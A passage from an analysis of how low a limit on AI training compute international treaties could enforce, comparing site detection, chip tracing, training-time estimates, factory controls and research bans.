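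The proposals differ most on the use of existing models. The Miotti-Wasil treaty would ban any model above 10^24 FLOP, even for customers. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people use old models but forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, including research done by those models. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They did not think the models of August 2025 were capable enough for this to matter much, but they expected monitoring to become harder with every improvement made before a treaty began.

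## How low a limit can be enforced

A limit on training runs works only if governments can catch people who break it, and the main practical argument for a higher limit is that larger runs are easier to detect. A very large run needs a large facility that uses as much electricity as a town and can be recognized in satellite images, while a smaller run can take place in a building that looks like any other.

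A low limit would be hard to enforce mainly on secret projects. Governments could enforce one on a company that declares its chips and admits inspectors, but they would have much more trouble with a training run on undeclared chips.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They conclude that only the third task becomes intractable as the limit falls.

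The limit makes little difference to control over monitored chips, because inspectors watch all of them. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remain, they can have the site's power cut. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that power readings could probably confirm a shutdown, though the shutdown would also stop any ordinary computing at the site. A lower limit raises the cost of monitoring, however, because more organisations can break it.

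New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor. If the limit were low enough, a secret factory making simpler chips might become a threat, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the small data centres that would already be a problem at that limit.

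Undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because these sites give off weaker signals and many more buildings could house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Visiting each site once within 120 days would take up to 11 inspections a day for those above 10 megawatts and up to 250 a day for those above 0.1 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use.

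The contrast between the tasks may be too sharp. Koopmanschap and Barten assume the best proposed measures are enough to control monitored and new chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less confident about monitored chips. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. But they also think the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The other three (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

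### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel.

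Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the only four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but deliberately hidden sites are harder to detect. They say nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They call this range highly uncertain.

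Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about smaller sites. They say it is easy to find sites with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100. They are more optimistic partly because they expect governments to use legal powers at home, such as mandatory reporting and access to sales records. These powers work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but they are much less useful if the government itself is hiding chips from other countries.

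### Tracing chips to their owners

Investigators can also use sales records to find chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including many smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

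This bound is very loose, because the data are not precise enough to account for the last million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed about a million from the "other" category. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of these chips are probably spread among numerous buyers, since Chinese vendors told reporters about orders of a few hundred to a few thousand.

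Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's database has since grown, and its *Methodology* now estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database focuses on large sites, and Epoch AI warns that it could be missing many below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI relies only on open sources, so governments with inspectors and legal powers should be able to find more.

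### How long each size of site needs

The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three limits, assuming 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, as before.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
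| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume faster computation than the table does, and their assumptions would make every time in the table about 60% shorter.

At first sight the table favours a limit of 10^25 FLOP, since anyone who wanted to reach it within a month would need about 10,000 H100s, which is roughly the smallest site that inspectors can expect to find. Reaching 10^24 in a month takes only 1,000. But a developer who is breaking the law during a worldwide pause has less reason to hurry, because law-abiding competitors are not training larger models. With a full year, the number of H100s needed is:

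10^24 FLOP: 10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 80

10^25 FLOP: about 800

10^26 FLOP: about 8,000

A site with 10,000 H100s could reach about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors can reliably find only sites of that size or larger, the lowest limit they can enforce by detection alone is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for training runs of up to a year. A developer willing to train slowly could therefore exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP at a smaller site that inspectors might not find.

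In reports on chip smuggling, one vendor in China described a single order of 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, a training run on them could reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks and 10^25 in under five months.

More efficient chips also let a site do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At the projected efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400, and could reach 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks.

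Scher and colleagues' schedule for finding chips closely matches these training times. They would register sites with over 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the treaty, those with over 1,000 by day 10 and those with over 100 by day 100. On their assumptions, clusters of these sizes would need 1.2, 12 and 117 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would arrive just before a cluster at the bottom of each range could finish a prohibited run, though larger clusters could finish sooner. The plan allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters, and 16 H100s would also need two years to reach the limit.

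### A safe limit may be too low to verify

The lowest limits seem safest but are the hardest to verify. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is cautious, but 80 H100s could reach it in a year. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which about 79,000 H100s could reach in a year. Inspectors would probably find that many chips unless someone went to great lengths to hide them. But 10^27 FLOP is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so both proposals would still allow larger training runs than any with a published estimate.

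Better training methods make a limit harder to enforce because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, which requires 79,000 H100s running for a year. 10,000 H100s will be enough in 1.9 years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, or in 11 months if it falls 10×. Someone could then train the dangerous model at a site that inspectors might well miss. A limit kept at 10^27 FLOP would allow this training, and a lower limit would ban runs that inspectors could not reliably detect.

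The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for banning only what inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues point out that it left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. The treaty was still useful because it stopped countries from testing in the atmosphere. A similar limit on training runs would be useful only if the runs it allowed were safe, or at least much less dangerous than the ones it banned.

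### Controlling chips at the factory

Monitoring new chips from the factory onwards would make hidden sites easier to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips could escape monitoring, inspectors would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips wore out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, though someone running a secret project might keep old ones going for longer.

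This is a strong reply to the growth in computing power, but a weaker one to better training methods. Even if a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s never grew, better methods might reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model to what the cluster could provide. The reply also depends on chip production remaining concentrated, and Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own supply chain.

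It would work best if it began early. In a single quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, about three times the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If 1% of that quarter's shipments went missing, the missing chips could supply twenty sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each.

### Restricting research

Research bans like those in Scher and colleagues' treaty would slow the progress that forces the limit down. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising such research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a 90% cut would reduce a 3× yearly improvement to:

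3^0.1 ≈ 1.12×

The compute needed for a given capability would then take about 21 years to fall tenfold, instead of two. If the yearly improvement were 10×, it would drop to about 1.26×, and a tenfold fall would take ten years instead of one. A fixed limit would last far longer, but Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Progress might also slow less than effort if the few people who kept working were the most capable.

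Research is harder to detect than training. Eight H100-equivalents would have been enough for about half the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers who want to improve the best models also need to test their ideas at larger scale, and inspectors are more likely to notice those tests.

Inspectors could also watch people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands have the relevant skills, and lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, searches and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher suggests modelling the rewards on an American programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An unfamiliar method in the code of an approved training run might also show that someone had been doing forbidden research.

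Monitoring human researchers will help less if AI systems take over the research, as companies intend. Scher says AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, although fewer people would object to monitoring them intrusively.

### Accepting imperfect detection

Supporters of a low limit can also accept that some violations will go undetected. Gan's model, for example, requires inspectors to find cheating often enough to make it a bad bet, not to find every case. A long run at a small site gives them more time. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering a project each month. A run of 29 days would have about a 5% chance of discovery, and one of 290 days a 39% chance:

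1 − 0.95^9.5 ≈ 0.39

But the monthly chance would probably be lower for the smaller site, which might cancel out much of this advantage.

Using several detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have an 88% chance. Small sites reduce this benefit because they have less cooling equipment, use less power and employ fewer people who might talk, so several methods tend to fail at once.

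More inspection may also expose strategically valuable information. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes this argument about an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. It adds that limiting the checks leaves uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks. Lowering the limit would worsen this problem, because inspectors would need to check more sites, including smaller ones.

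Imperfect detection would still restrict the size of secret runs. If inspectors found every site above 10,000 H100s, the largest secret run possible in a year would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. If someone hid 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but cannot rule out, the run could reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4.
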